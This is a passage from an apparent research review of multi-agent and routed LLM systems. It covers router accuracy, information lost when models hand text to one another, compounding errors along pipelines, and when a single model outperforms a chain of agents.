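Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, on 800 questions covering eight kinds of task. The routers were between 1.0 and 10.5 percentage points less accurate than a random choice between two well-chosen models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost. The smallest gap was within the margin of error, but the researchers had fitted that router to their own training data.

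Many routers sent nearly all questions from a given source to a single model, regardless of difficulty. They also chose among many models that were neither the cheapest nor the best for their price. The random choice did well mainly because its two models were such good value. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, which left little for any router to gain.

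Wang and colleagues also tested whether the 26 models in their study had different specialities. They started with a formula that gives each model a single ability θ and each question a single difficulty d, and predicts a correct answer with probability σ(θ − d). Under this formula there are no specialists, because a stronger model has a better chance on every question. They then let each model have up to eight additional strengths that could match features of a question, which reduced the prediction error only from 0.27 to 0.24 (each ±0.02). The models specialised only weakly, as one would expect of general models trained on similar material.

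Truly narrow models would not fit the formula. A chemistry model would beat a law model on chemistry and lose to it on law, so no single ranking could describe both. A subject label would also help a router much more than it did in these tests. Choosing between AlphaFold and a model that reads contracts, for example, is easy. The poor record of commercial routers is therefore weak evidence against using open specialists for single-domain questions. The one-specialist bound holds regardless, and it becomes more restrictive as the models become narrower.

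### Switching specialists at every token

The bound assumes that one model writes the whole answer. A router that picks a specialist for each token can produce an answer that no single specialist would have written. In the solvent problem, the chemistry model could write the vapour figure, the law model could add the legal class, and the chemistry model could then lower the temperature, with each model reading everything written so far. This is the best objection to the bound because the specialists stay separate but still contribute to one line of reasoning.

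In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) compared choosing an adapter at every token with choosing one for the whole prompt. They trained separate adapters for five tasks on one base model, then tested them on prompts that each combined a maths problem with an unrelated yes-or-no question about a passage. Choosing at every token scored 66.02 on average, against 62.75 for choosing once per prompt. The gain came entirely from the reading question, and the maths score fell slightly. This shows that a router can switch adapters within one piece of text. But neither answer depended on the other, so two ordinary routing decisions could have handled each prompt.

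*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* goes further. Its router is itself a language model, and at every token it produces both a weight for each specialist and its own scores for the next token. The system runs the specialist with the highest weight and adds the two sets of scores:

log π_final = log π_router + log π_expert

Each π is a probability distribution over the next token, and the system rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. The router can thus correct the specialist it has chosen. The developers first train the router to choose a specialist, counting only the positions where the specialists disagree about the next token. They then hold the specialists fixed and train the router's own scores on pairs of better and worse answers.

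The paper gives a theoretical reason why choosing between specialists is not enough on its own. Suppose that after any beginning of an answer, at least one specialist's next token is within Δ of the best achievable value. A router that always finds that specialist then loses at most TΔ over an answer of T tokens. But the assumption has to hold for every beginning, including bad ones that never appeared in training. The paper proves that if it holds only for good beginnings, no router that judges by what an ideal writer could still achieve can guarantee a nearly optimal answer, even when some sequence of choices would produce one.

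The proof constructs a case in which the specialists can finish the answer successfully only after one particular sequence of choices over the first half. An ideal writer could still recover after any other sequence. The router's only information is what the ideal writer could achieve, which is the same for every sequence, so it has to guess. With three specialists and a 40-token answer, the first half has 3^20 possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion. A router that guesses wrong gets little more than half of the possible reward.

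An integration task could cause the same problem. A draft may look promising to someone who knows both chemistry and law but reach a point where neither specialist can continue it. However, the theorem describes a worst case and limits what the router can observe. A router trained on how its own specialists' drafts turned out would have information that the theorem doesn't allow it, and might learn to avoid drafts that its specialists can't finish.

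FusionRoute avoids the limit by letting the router contribute to the answer's text. If neither specialist would produce the sentence that connects the vapour figure to the legal class, the router's own scores can supply it, provided that the router has learned the connection. In the experiments, the router began as a copy of the instruction-following specialist, so it was as large as the models it coordinated, and was then trained on a mixture of maths, code and instructions. FusionRoute therefore works by adding a general model, which is consistent with the claim that assemblies of specialists need one.

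The results support the same conclusion. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks for specialists built on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2.

 The last row averages the best specialist's score on each benchmark.

| System | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Choosing a specialist at every token, without the router's own scores | 52.2% | 38.4% |
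| One model tuned on the same data, without specialists | 53.6% | 39.4% |
| FusionRoute | 56.6% | 42.6% |
| Best specialist for each benchmark | 58.2% | 44.6% |

In both families, choosing among specialists at every token did worse than tuning one model on the mixed data. Adding the router's own scores raised the result above the tuned model's, so the specialists contributed something that model lacked. But a router that simply recognised each benchmark and sent all its questions to the best specialist would have done even better.

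*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* uses "mixed-domain" to describe an evaluation whose questions come from different fields. Two of the benchmarks test maths, two test programming and one tests following instructions, and none is designed to make one field's answer depend on another's. A further comparison used 500 general prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the researchers did not select those for needing two fields either. In one of the paper's examples, a word problem about pens, the maths and coding specialists wrote most of the reasoning and the instruction-following model supplied phrases such as "According to", but one maths model could have solved the problem alone.

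## What is lost when one model hands text to another

Specialist models that work on the same answer have to put their parts of it into words. If the chemistry model in the solvent problem goes first, it reads the factory's request, works out which solvents would be suitable, selects the information to pass to the law model and writes it in a message. The law model then works from that message alone.

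The handoff can fail in three ways. The chemistry model may leave out the process temperature because its instructions ask for a short message. It may write that a solvent gives off two kilograms of vapour an hour when it calculated two kilograms a batch. Or it may never mention how many hours a day the process runs, because nothing in its training suggests that a plant's legal class could depend on that. Better instructions may fix the first two failures, but the third continues until someone discovers that the fact matters. All three add to the loss in Chu and Shen's theory of sufficient messages, which assumes a sender that reasons perfectly.

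### Leaving out what a later stage needs

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured the cost of handoffs while keeping the rest of the pipeline fixed. In their main pipeline, four calls to the same model solve a maths problem. The first call lists the quantities and the question, the next one writes down the arithmetic to do, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. In the strict version, only the first call sees the problem, and each later call sees only the output of the call before it. In the full version, every call also sees the original problem. The model, the instructions and the limit on output length stay the same, so the difference in accuracy is the price of the handoffs:

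tax = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict)

The experiments covered 21 open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters, with 200 problems for each combination of model, pipeline and benchmark. Google's gemma-3-12B had the largest drop in accuracy, on a set of competition problems called MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of them in the strict version of the four-call pipeline, 55.5% when each call could see the problem again, and 79.5% in a single call. Hiding the problem therefore lowered its score by 40.5 percentage points, and splitting the work into four calls lowered it by another 24 even with nothing hidden.

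Most models lost less. For this pipeline, the loss was clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems. Across all the pipelines, where a single call beat the strict version by more than five points, showing the problem again closed a median of 63% of the gap. Even with the problem shown again, the four-call pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

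Showing the problem again also makes the prompt longer, which might affect accuracy by itself. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced all but at most one word of the problem with blanks and kept the layout. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem, but on GSM-Hard the three models they tested scored 0.5 to 1 point lower with it than with the strict version. Showing half of the words recovered almost nothing, and showing three quarters recovered 15% to 40% of the loss. Showing part of the problem may have helped so little because a problem with one condition missing is usually a different problem. Bu and colleagues did not test whether the strict version would catch up if it could use the extra tokens for more reasoning.

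Much of the tax depended on whether the call was told to pass on the relationships between quantities. Suppose Anna has twice as many stamps as Ben, and together they have 36. A list of the quantities and the question might read "2; 36; how many does Ben have?" This fits the original problem, where the answer is 12, but it also fits one in which Anna has two more stamps than Ben, where the answer is 17. Bu and colleagues compared an instruction to pass on the numerical quantities and the question with one that also asked for "every relationship stated between them". They also varied whether the call wrote prose or a list. The table gives the tax in points for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in a pipeline of three calls.

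| What the call passes on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, relationships and question | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |

With a list, the extra words cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. They reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. The loss may have been smaller with prose because it is hard to put two numbers in a sentence without stating how they are related. The mathematical wording of the instructions also caused some of the loss. Rewriting this pipeline's instructions without that wording reduced the loss from bare lists by 11.5 to 35 points for each of the seven models that had shown a loss. In a four-call pipeline, however, similar rewording did not reduce gemma-3-12B's loss.

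In the experiment, a pipeline had a lossy handoff between its second and third calls, and only one call could receive the original problem again. Giving it to the third call worked better than giving it to the second for all seven models on both benchmarks, even though later calls depend on earlier ones. The second call still had to pass its output through the same lossy message. On MATH-500, every model did worse when the second call received the problem than when neither did. Gemma-3-12B, for example, lost 2.5 points that way but regained 23.5 when the third call received the problem.

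Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the instructions which call would lose performance. They expected a loss at a call that may output only an expression, and none at a call that may reason step by step. They sealed seven predictions before running two new pipelines. Four of these could distinguish their rule from a rival rule based only on the kind of message a call receives. Three of the four failed, and the other could not be scored. In one of the new pipelines, gemma-3-12B lost 9.0 points at the call restricted to expressions and 46.0 at the call allowed to reason. Allowing a call to reason evidently does not let it recover facts it never received, and a designer has to test one call at a time to find the weak handoff.

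Newer models still lost accuracy in the strict pipeline, but one of them recovered nearly all of it when every call saw the problem. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call, 45.0% in the strict pipeline and 82.0% when every call saw the problem. Almost all of its loss therefore came from hiding the problem rather than from dividing the work. The loss is probably smaller outside mathematics. It was smaller in all four comparisons on a simple task with letters, the only other task that gave clean results, though these comparisons covered only two models.

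Omissions also happen in systems that were not designed to be strict. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a model that builds software agents describes each coding job to a second model in free text and doesn't have to copy the names of data fields exactly. A needed detail went missing in 29 of 292 builds, most of them for reviewing compliance. Compliance-review builds with a missing detail scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for other compliance-review builds. The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never omitted the needed field.

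A pipeline of specialists could easily use the same repair by showing every specialist the user's question, but that restores only what the user wrote. The vapour figure comes from the chemistry model's knowledge, so showing the law model the question would not supply it. In Bu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, everything a later call lacked was in the problem or could be derived from it with mathematics the same model had learned.

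### Writing facts down wrongly

A sender can also include everything but state some of it incorrectly. *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues at Apple, 2026) measures this. One model turns an arithmetic expression, such as (A + B) × C, into a word problem without mathematical symbols. Another model, given only the word problem, converts it back into an expression, and a program checks whether the two expressions are equivalent. Sixteen models took both roles in every possible pairing, on 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations.

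The best pair was GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, which recovered 92.9% of the expressions. The twelve open models averaged only 9.4% among themselves. Writing and reading were different skills. Gemma-3-27B recovered 64.8% of the expressions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had put into words, but Gemini recovered only 4.4% of those that Gemma had. An assembly that assigns these jobs by overall ability could therefore give the writing to a model that is better at reading.

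The researchers attributed a failure to the writer when none of the sixteen readers could recover the original expression, as happened in at least 73.6% of failures. Sometimes most readers agreed on the same wrong expression. In those cases the word problem was clear but described a different expression, and a receiver cannot detect this from the text alone. Weak writers account for much of the 73.6%, however. When one of the four frontier models wrote the problem, 60% to 97% of the failures were reading errors.

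Some of the loss came from the prose itself. The larger Qwen3 models recovered 85% to 88% of expressions from structured notation, 18 to 20 points more than from the best writer's prose. Training also helped. After about 3,600 practice examples, the ten open models wrote word problems that readers decoded 52% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not have this training. But the practice examples used the same operations and expression shapes as the test. After training on unrelated operations and vocabulary, even the best writer's problems were decoded only 33% of the time.

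These conditions are harsher than most handoffs, since the models could use neither symbols nor written reasoning. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested messages that were more like office memos. Each brief contained twelve separate facts, such as who owns a job, when it is due and what nobody may do. A model rewrote the whole brief from the previous message, six times in a row. Two of the five formats tested were prose, one free and one with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. The three structured formats were JSON with a fixed set of labelled fields, subject–predicate–object lines, and lines that pair a label with a value. A strong model then answered twelve questions from each message.

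With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format. Prose with the copying instruction kept all of them and used 143 tokens per message, while JSON kept 99.8% and used 194. When the model also had to analyse the brief before passing it on, its messages were longer but not measurably less accurate. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, between 61% and 82% of the facts survived, and the copying instruction again did best.

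The small model lost a good deal in the first handoff. After it, 96% of the facts survived in prose with the copying instruction and 80% in JSON, although JSON then lost much less over the remaining five handoffs. In three formats, the final message contained the right words more often than the grader could answer the question correctly from it. This suggests that the small model kept names and numbers but mixed up which belonged to which.

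Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one in the small model's third message. The wrong name was still there at the end of 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, but it did not detectably harm the other eleven facts. No format could have corrected it, because nothing else in the message showed that it was wrong. A reader who knows the subject might reject an impossible vapour figure, but a law model probably has no basis for doubting one.

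The near-perfect relay does not contradict the decomposition tax, because the tasks were different. Zeng's models had to pass on everything, while the first call in Bu and colleagues' pipeline had to choose what to keep. A strong model copies reliably, so the main danger is in selecting and transforming, and a chemistry model that writes for a lawyer has to do both.

### Facts that nobody knows to ask for

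Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested what happens when agents do not know that the others lack a fact. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, adapts the hidden profile, a design from social psychology. Every member of a group receives the same facts, which favour a wrong option, and a fact that nobody else has. Together, these private facts point to the right option.

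In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They all read that West City and East Town have good shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill. None of the four facts is decisive alone, so each leader has little reason to think their own fact is important.

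HiddenBench has 65 such tasks, which the researchers ran on 15 models, in groups of copies of the same model. After discussion, agents with the facts spread among them chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at pooling facts, with groups scoring 67.1%, but a single agent with all the facts scored 98.1%. Models that were better at solving the tasks alone were not reliably better at pooling.

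People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that groups discuss shared facts much more than facts only one member has, and find the right answer less often than groups whose members all have every fact. Li and colleagues gave three of their tasks to 96 people in groups of four. When the facts were split among members, 12.5% of participants chose correctly before a 15-minute chat and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, and reached 73.3% with all the facts. It was better than the participants at using a full set of facts but worse at combining facts that were split up, though 24 groups are too few for a precise comparison.

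In a further test on 18 tasks, the researchers added everything each agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the failure lay in sharing them. Prompting the agents to share their facts worked much less well than adding the facts directly. On the three tasks that people also tried, GPT-4.1 reached 46.7% when instructed to share all information and 36.7% when warned that the others might know different things. The standard prompt limits each message to one or two sentences, which may have restricted what the agents shared even when they followed these prompts.

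A simple communication protocol recovered most of the loss without requiring agents to share everything they knew. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%, and the smaller Flash-Lite's from 4.3% to 74.3%. Asking for a reason against the leading option probably helps because it makes an odd private fact relevant. The protocol would help less if each agent had hundreds of facts, as a specialist does, because one or two per round would be a small sample.

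In HiddenBench, the private facts were complete sentences that an agent could repeat. A sender may instead have only seen evidence that it has not yet understood. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. In one, two lamps display the settings that two dials need, but the player sees only lamps that change and games that suddenly end. The rules of each world fit into 300 characters, and a model that receives them nearly always does well. Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and kept its whole history with eight agents that played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters.

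All six models scored lower with notes than with their full history. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.57 points out of 5 in the later rounds with its full history and 4.12 with notes. Liu then looked for the cause in the ten worlds where each model had lost the most. The table gives the scores of a second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on its ten worlds.

| What the player of each round has | Mean score (0–5) |
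|---|---|
| Its own full history | 4.24 |
| The full record of earlier players | 4.29 |
| A note whose writer could read the full record | 3.47 |
| A note whose writer saw only the last note and one round | 1.65 |

Replacing the agent caused no loss as long as the new one could read the record. Most of the loss arose because the writers of the notes had seen too little. A rule that takes several rounds to work out looks like a stray observation to each writer, who leaves it out. Letting the writers read the full record recovered 70% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss on these worlds and 82% of Astra's, with notes no longer than before. Sol's notes also stated 47% of the rules, up from 24%. Asking for a better note did not help. Sol scored 1.57 when it had to list what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open.

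This remedy may not work for specialists. Liu's writers could find the rule in the full record because they had the general ability to recognise it. A chemistry model can be given the complete record of the solvent case and still fail to identify that the daily running hours have a legal meaning.

### What narrow specialists would change

Bu and colleagues, Zeng, Li and colleagues and Liu all let copies of one general model write to each other. Their results show how much is lost in a handoff, but not how much narrow specialization adds to that loss. Suau and colleagues paired different models and found almost no advantage when the writer and reader came from the same family. Mixing developers therefore seems harmless in itself, but all sixteen of their models were general models that had learned the same arithmetic.

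Specialist models trained on different fields may use the same word for different things. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of "transmission", which for an epidemiologist involves infection and the mixing of populations, and for a financial analyst means the spread of information and trouble through a market. A general model has been trained on both literatures and can usually tell from context which meaning is intended, but a narrow model may assume its own field's meaning and continue confidently.

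In the closest test of this, *Cyber Academia-Chemical Engineering (CA-ChemE)*, Jiang, Xu and Zhou (2025) simulated a community of chemical engineers. They gave seven agents separate libraries of papers on subjects such as molecular design and process safety. Adding an agent that translated terms between fields improved conversations between experts in distant fields by 8.5%, but between those in neighbouring fields by only 0.8%. This fits the idea that something is lost when experts use different vocabularies, but the scores rate the quality of the dialogue, not whether the answers were correct. The experts were also built on general models, and the translator needed the breadth that Ngo expected of a coordinator.

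Fuller messages are the most promising remedy, since showing the problem again, requiring disclosure and giving access to the full record each recovered much of what was lost. But more text is not always better. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model take over another's unfinished programming task. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over from the weaker Haiku 4.5, it recovered 47% of the difference in quality between the two if it received the full record of Haiku's work, and 64% if it received only the edited files. For a pair of GPT-5.6 models, the figures were 36% with the full record and 84% with only the files. The weaker model's mistaken attempts seem to have misled the stronger one.

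In the other direction, Haiku kept 50% of Opus's advantage when it could read the record of how Opus had worked, but only 28% when it had just the files. A law model that receives a chemistry model's work is like Haiku in that it knows less about the subject than the sender does. That favours sending the reasoning along with the result, provided the law model can follow it. Haiku could follow Opus's reasoning, but Haiku is a general model trained on plenty of code.

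## How errors add up along a chain, and when a chain still wins

Small losses at each handoff compound into a large one in a long pipeline. Suppose each step succeeds with probability s regardless of what came before, and the answer is right only if every step succeeds. Then a pipeline of n steps gives the right answer with probability sⁿ. If s = 0.95, a ten-step pipeline is right about 60% of the time, and a fifty-step pipeline about 8%.

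A checker that catches and corrects half of all errors lowers each step's failure rate to 2.5%, so ten steps succeed about 78% of the time. Twenty steps with the checker succeed about as often as ten without it. But a checker may have the same gaps as the model it checks. If half of the errors it would otherwise catch come from these shared gaps, it catches only a quarter of all errors, and ten steps succeed about 68% of the time.

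The same arithmetic applies to a single model, because a long answer is also a chain of steps. In one test from *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models had to write out the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The disks had random labels, so the models could not recite a memorised solution, and the prompt gave an explicit rule for choosing every move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, along the curve that accumulating small random errors would produce. A pipeline therefore competes with a general model that also becomes less reliable over a long task.

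### When errors are not independent

The product rule can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Suppose every step is right on half of all problems, while on the other half each step fails 10% of the time. The average step succeeds 95% of the time, so the rule gives a 60% success rate for ten steps. The actual rate is 67%, because the failures fall on the same hard problems. The rule is too optimistic if s comes from short tasks and the steps of a long task are harder, or if it is applied to a series of checks that tend to miss the same errors.

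Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give an example of overlapping checks. In their four-agent pipeline, a researcher copied figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. After the first stage, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. In their model, a wrong figure starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation and then part of a narrative, and ends up invisible in an approved report. For instance, a wrong cost of sales turns into a growth rate and then into a sentence about supply chains.

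At each of the three handoffs, a program compared the figures with reference values. The first check missed 24.6% of errors, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%. If the checks were independent, 10.6% of errors would escape all three, but 23.1% did. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the later checks mostly found errors that the first had already found.

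Without any checks, 60.7% of the wrong figures survived into the final report. A single check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, while checks at every handoff reduced it to 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the end check's small effect to later stages, which destroy the form in which someone could verify a claim. A simpler explanation is that the end check could flag an error but no agent remained to correct it. In a separate test without checks at the handoffs, GPT-4o and a matching program together still detected 76.3% of the errors in the final output, down from 97.7% after the first stage. An end check might therefore have done much better if an agent had been able to act on it.

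The early checks also had an advantage that an assembly of specialists would usually lack, because they compared each figure with a trusted reference.

### The argument that a single model cannot do worse

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that passing messages cannot improve on a single model that sees everything. The argument has four steps:

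1. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single model can see, including its own earlier reasoning, and M the messages between the agents of a pipeline. The agents produce M from C, possibly with some randomness, so M = g(C).
2. M is then related to Y only through C. Someone who already has C learns nothing more about Y from M.
3. By the data processing inequality, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I is mutual information, the measure behind Chu and Shen's reporting loss. Summarising or analysing C can lose information about Y but cannot create any.
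4. Whatever rule the last agent uses to get an answer from M, a single model could write the same M for itself and apply the same rule. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

This compares the best possible uses of C and M. It applies to an actual model only if the model can use everything in its context, however long, a premise Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization".

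Ao and colleagues prove a more general result. Even when individual stages also receive private signals, such as the output of a tool, no network of agents can beat an ideal decision-maker who sees all of those signals directly. They also derive a counterpart to the product rule that does not require independence. When they measure prediction errors on a logarithmic scale, each message in a serial chain adds a loss of zero or more, and these losses add up to the total loss.

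One study tested relays on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly alone, 41.2% in a relay of two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. These relays were unusually harsh, because the first agent was told to analyse the question without answering it and the later agents never saw the question. The results do not fit a constant loss per step, since the first handoff caused most of the drop in accuracy and the second caused no further drop. In a three-agent comparison on 50 of the questions, accuracy was 75.2% when agents passed on four probabilities and 58.1% when they passed on prose.

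### Testing the argument with equal budgets

A team of agents usually writes more text than a single agent, so it may win simply by doing more reasoning. Tran and Kiela gave both the same limit on reasoning tokens. They used FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and the four-hop questions from a similar set called MuSiQue, in which a model must find and use four facts to reach the answer. In the pipeline, a planner divided the question into ordered steps, workers shared the budget and passed their results forward, and a final model combined the results. In the debate, two agents answered the whole question and criticised each other. The table averages four models over both sets of questions.

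| Reasoning-token limit | Single model | Pipeline | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

From 500 tokens upwards, the single model was ahead of the pipeline on average, by about four points at the larger budgets. The pipeline led at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because neither system can do useful reasoning with so few tokens. About half of the pipeline's lead there comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 36.8% on FRAMES as a single model and 65.4% in the pipeline. The Gemini models also tended to stop reasoning well before the limit in a single call and wrote more in total when the pipeline called them several times, so their budgets were not really equal. This favoured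 the pipeline, so the single model's lead at larger budgets is probably not an artefact of the limit.

Debate nearly caught up at the largest budgets. Both of its agents see the whole question, so its success is weak evidence about how well dividing a question into parts works.

Tran and Kiela also corrupted the context to test the premise that the single model uses it perfectly. With Qwen3-30B and 1,000 tokens, the single model led when they replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, but the pipeline was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single model's lead without reversing it.

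### What a specialist adds

The theorem assumes that the messages contain nothing the single model lacks. This was true in Tran and Kiela's experiments because every agent was a copy of the same model and received the same question. A specialist also draws on knowledge K in its own weights, so its message is M = g(C, K) and can contain information about the answer that is not in C. If we treat K as a skill rather than as information, the general model may be unable to write the message that the fourth step requires. In either case, the guarantee no longer applies.

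A weaker result still holds. A single model that has both C and K, and uses them perfectly, does at least as well as the assembly. This is the comparison in Ao and colleagues' theorem, whose ideal decision-maker sees every private signal. The theorem therefore supports using a general model that already knows everything the specialists know. Only tests on the field in question can establish whether a real model knows that much.

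Ao and colleagues tested a model with an outside source that had new information and with one that mostly did not. On questions about 200 invented entities, the model scored 24.3% alone and 82.7% when it could look the entities up. On the ordinary exam questions, it scored 87.2% with access to Wikipedia and 90.7% without. A specialist should therefore help most where the general model lacks information, for example on a company's unpublished chemistry. But the questions about invented entities named the entity, so the model did not have to work out what to look up.

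### When a growing context costs more than a handoff

The other premise, that a model uses a long context as well as a short one, is also doubtful. The premise matters because, in the model that Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) present in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, one central reader of all the messages is the best arrangement unless its context is limited, and a hierarchy of agents helps only by getting around that limit.

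Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate when splitting a task becomes worthwhile. If a step fails with probability ε, they define its cost as g = −log(1 − ε), so that multiplying the success probabilities corresponds to adding the costs. This cost rises with the amount of text in the context. A single model starts with c₀ tokens and adds k at every step, so at step t it works with c₀ + kt. A fresh agent that starts from a summary of s tokens works with only c₀ + s + k. The difference in cost is the attention tax at step t:

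aₜ = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

The handoff tax, h, is what the fresh agent loses by having a summary in place of the full record. If a new agent takes over after every step, a task of L steps has L − 1 handoffs. Splitting wins when

a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L > (L − 1)h

The attention tax starts small and grows, while the loss from each handoff, h, stays the same. If the attention tax eventually rises above h, there is a single depth beyond which splitting always beats the single model. If it never does, a chain that hands off after every step never beats the single model. When accuracy does not depend on context length, no chain can beat the single model, which agrees with Tran and Kiela.

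Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent reconciling a ledger of transactions. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and a summary takes 300. They assume a cost of g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c at context length c, and a handoff tax of 0.02. From the twelfth transaction on, continuing costs more than handing off. A chain that hands off after every transaction first wins at 22 transactions, because it must first make up for early handoffs that cost more than they saved. Handing off every four or five transactions works best in this example.

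Anchan and Sen then ran a real version with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. It had to keep an exact balance for a ledger in which some entries cancelled earlier ones, identified only by number. The single model worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the chain, each agent handled five transactions and left a note for the next. The single model's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens in the context to 71% with more than 36,000. From this curve and separate tests of handoffs, they predicted that the chain would start to outperform the single model at a depth of ten.

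A ledger counted as correct if every transaction other than a percentage fee was right and every note carried the balance forward unchanged. The score excluded these fees because they depend on the current balance, so one mistake makes later fees wrong too. Late in the ledgers, the chain got 283 of 340 fees wrong after a wrong balance, but 3 of 55 after a correct one.

| Transactions | Single model, predicted | Single model, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
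|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain also reached the exact final balance more often. It did so in 64% of ledgers against 49% at 20 transactions, and in 10% against none at 100. The predictions were close, but the experiment did not test the crossover, because even the shortest ledger was twice the predicted crossover depth. The estimate of the handoff tax was imprecise, with an interval that included zero. Anchan and Sen settled their analysis only after all the runs were complete.

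The handoffs worked well partly because the designers knew what a later agent would need. An entry could refer back at most twelve transactions, and each note contained the last twelve transactions and every open hold. Nobody can specify in advance what a note should contain for a task where the relevant facts become clear only later.

How quickly accuracy declines also depends on the task. In an earlier trial, Anchan and Sen padded arithmetic problems with up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The same small model did the arithmetic about equally well at every length, but at the longest it left out the requested answer line in 25.5% of its replies. The crossover will come later for models that handle long contexts better.

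Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent gets the same benefit if it clears its context between parts of a task, so a general model could write notes for itself and start afresh. Their experiment supports dividing long tasks, but not dividing them among specialists.

### A million steps without an error

The most striking success for a chain is reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4.1 mini solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each call to the model received the strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, and returned one move and the new position for the next call.

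Several calls voted on every move. The system accepted a move once it had k more votes than any other. If a call is right with probability p and all wrong calls choose the same alternative, the worst case, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in a thousand and no voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. Under this formula, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains remain practical. Voting on several moves at once would take far more computation, because whole sequences would have to match.

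The formula holds only if errors are independent from one call to the next, and they mostly were. In a trial that ran 10,000 positions twice, no position produced an error both times. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced errors shared across calls by discarding answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, since calls that wrote more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time.

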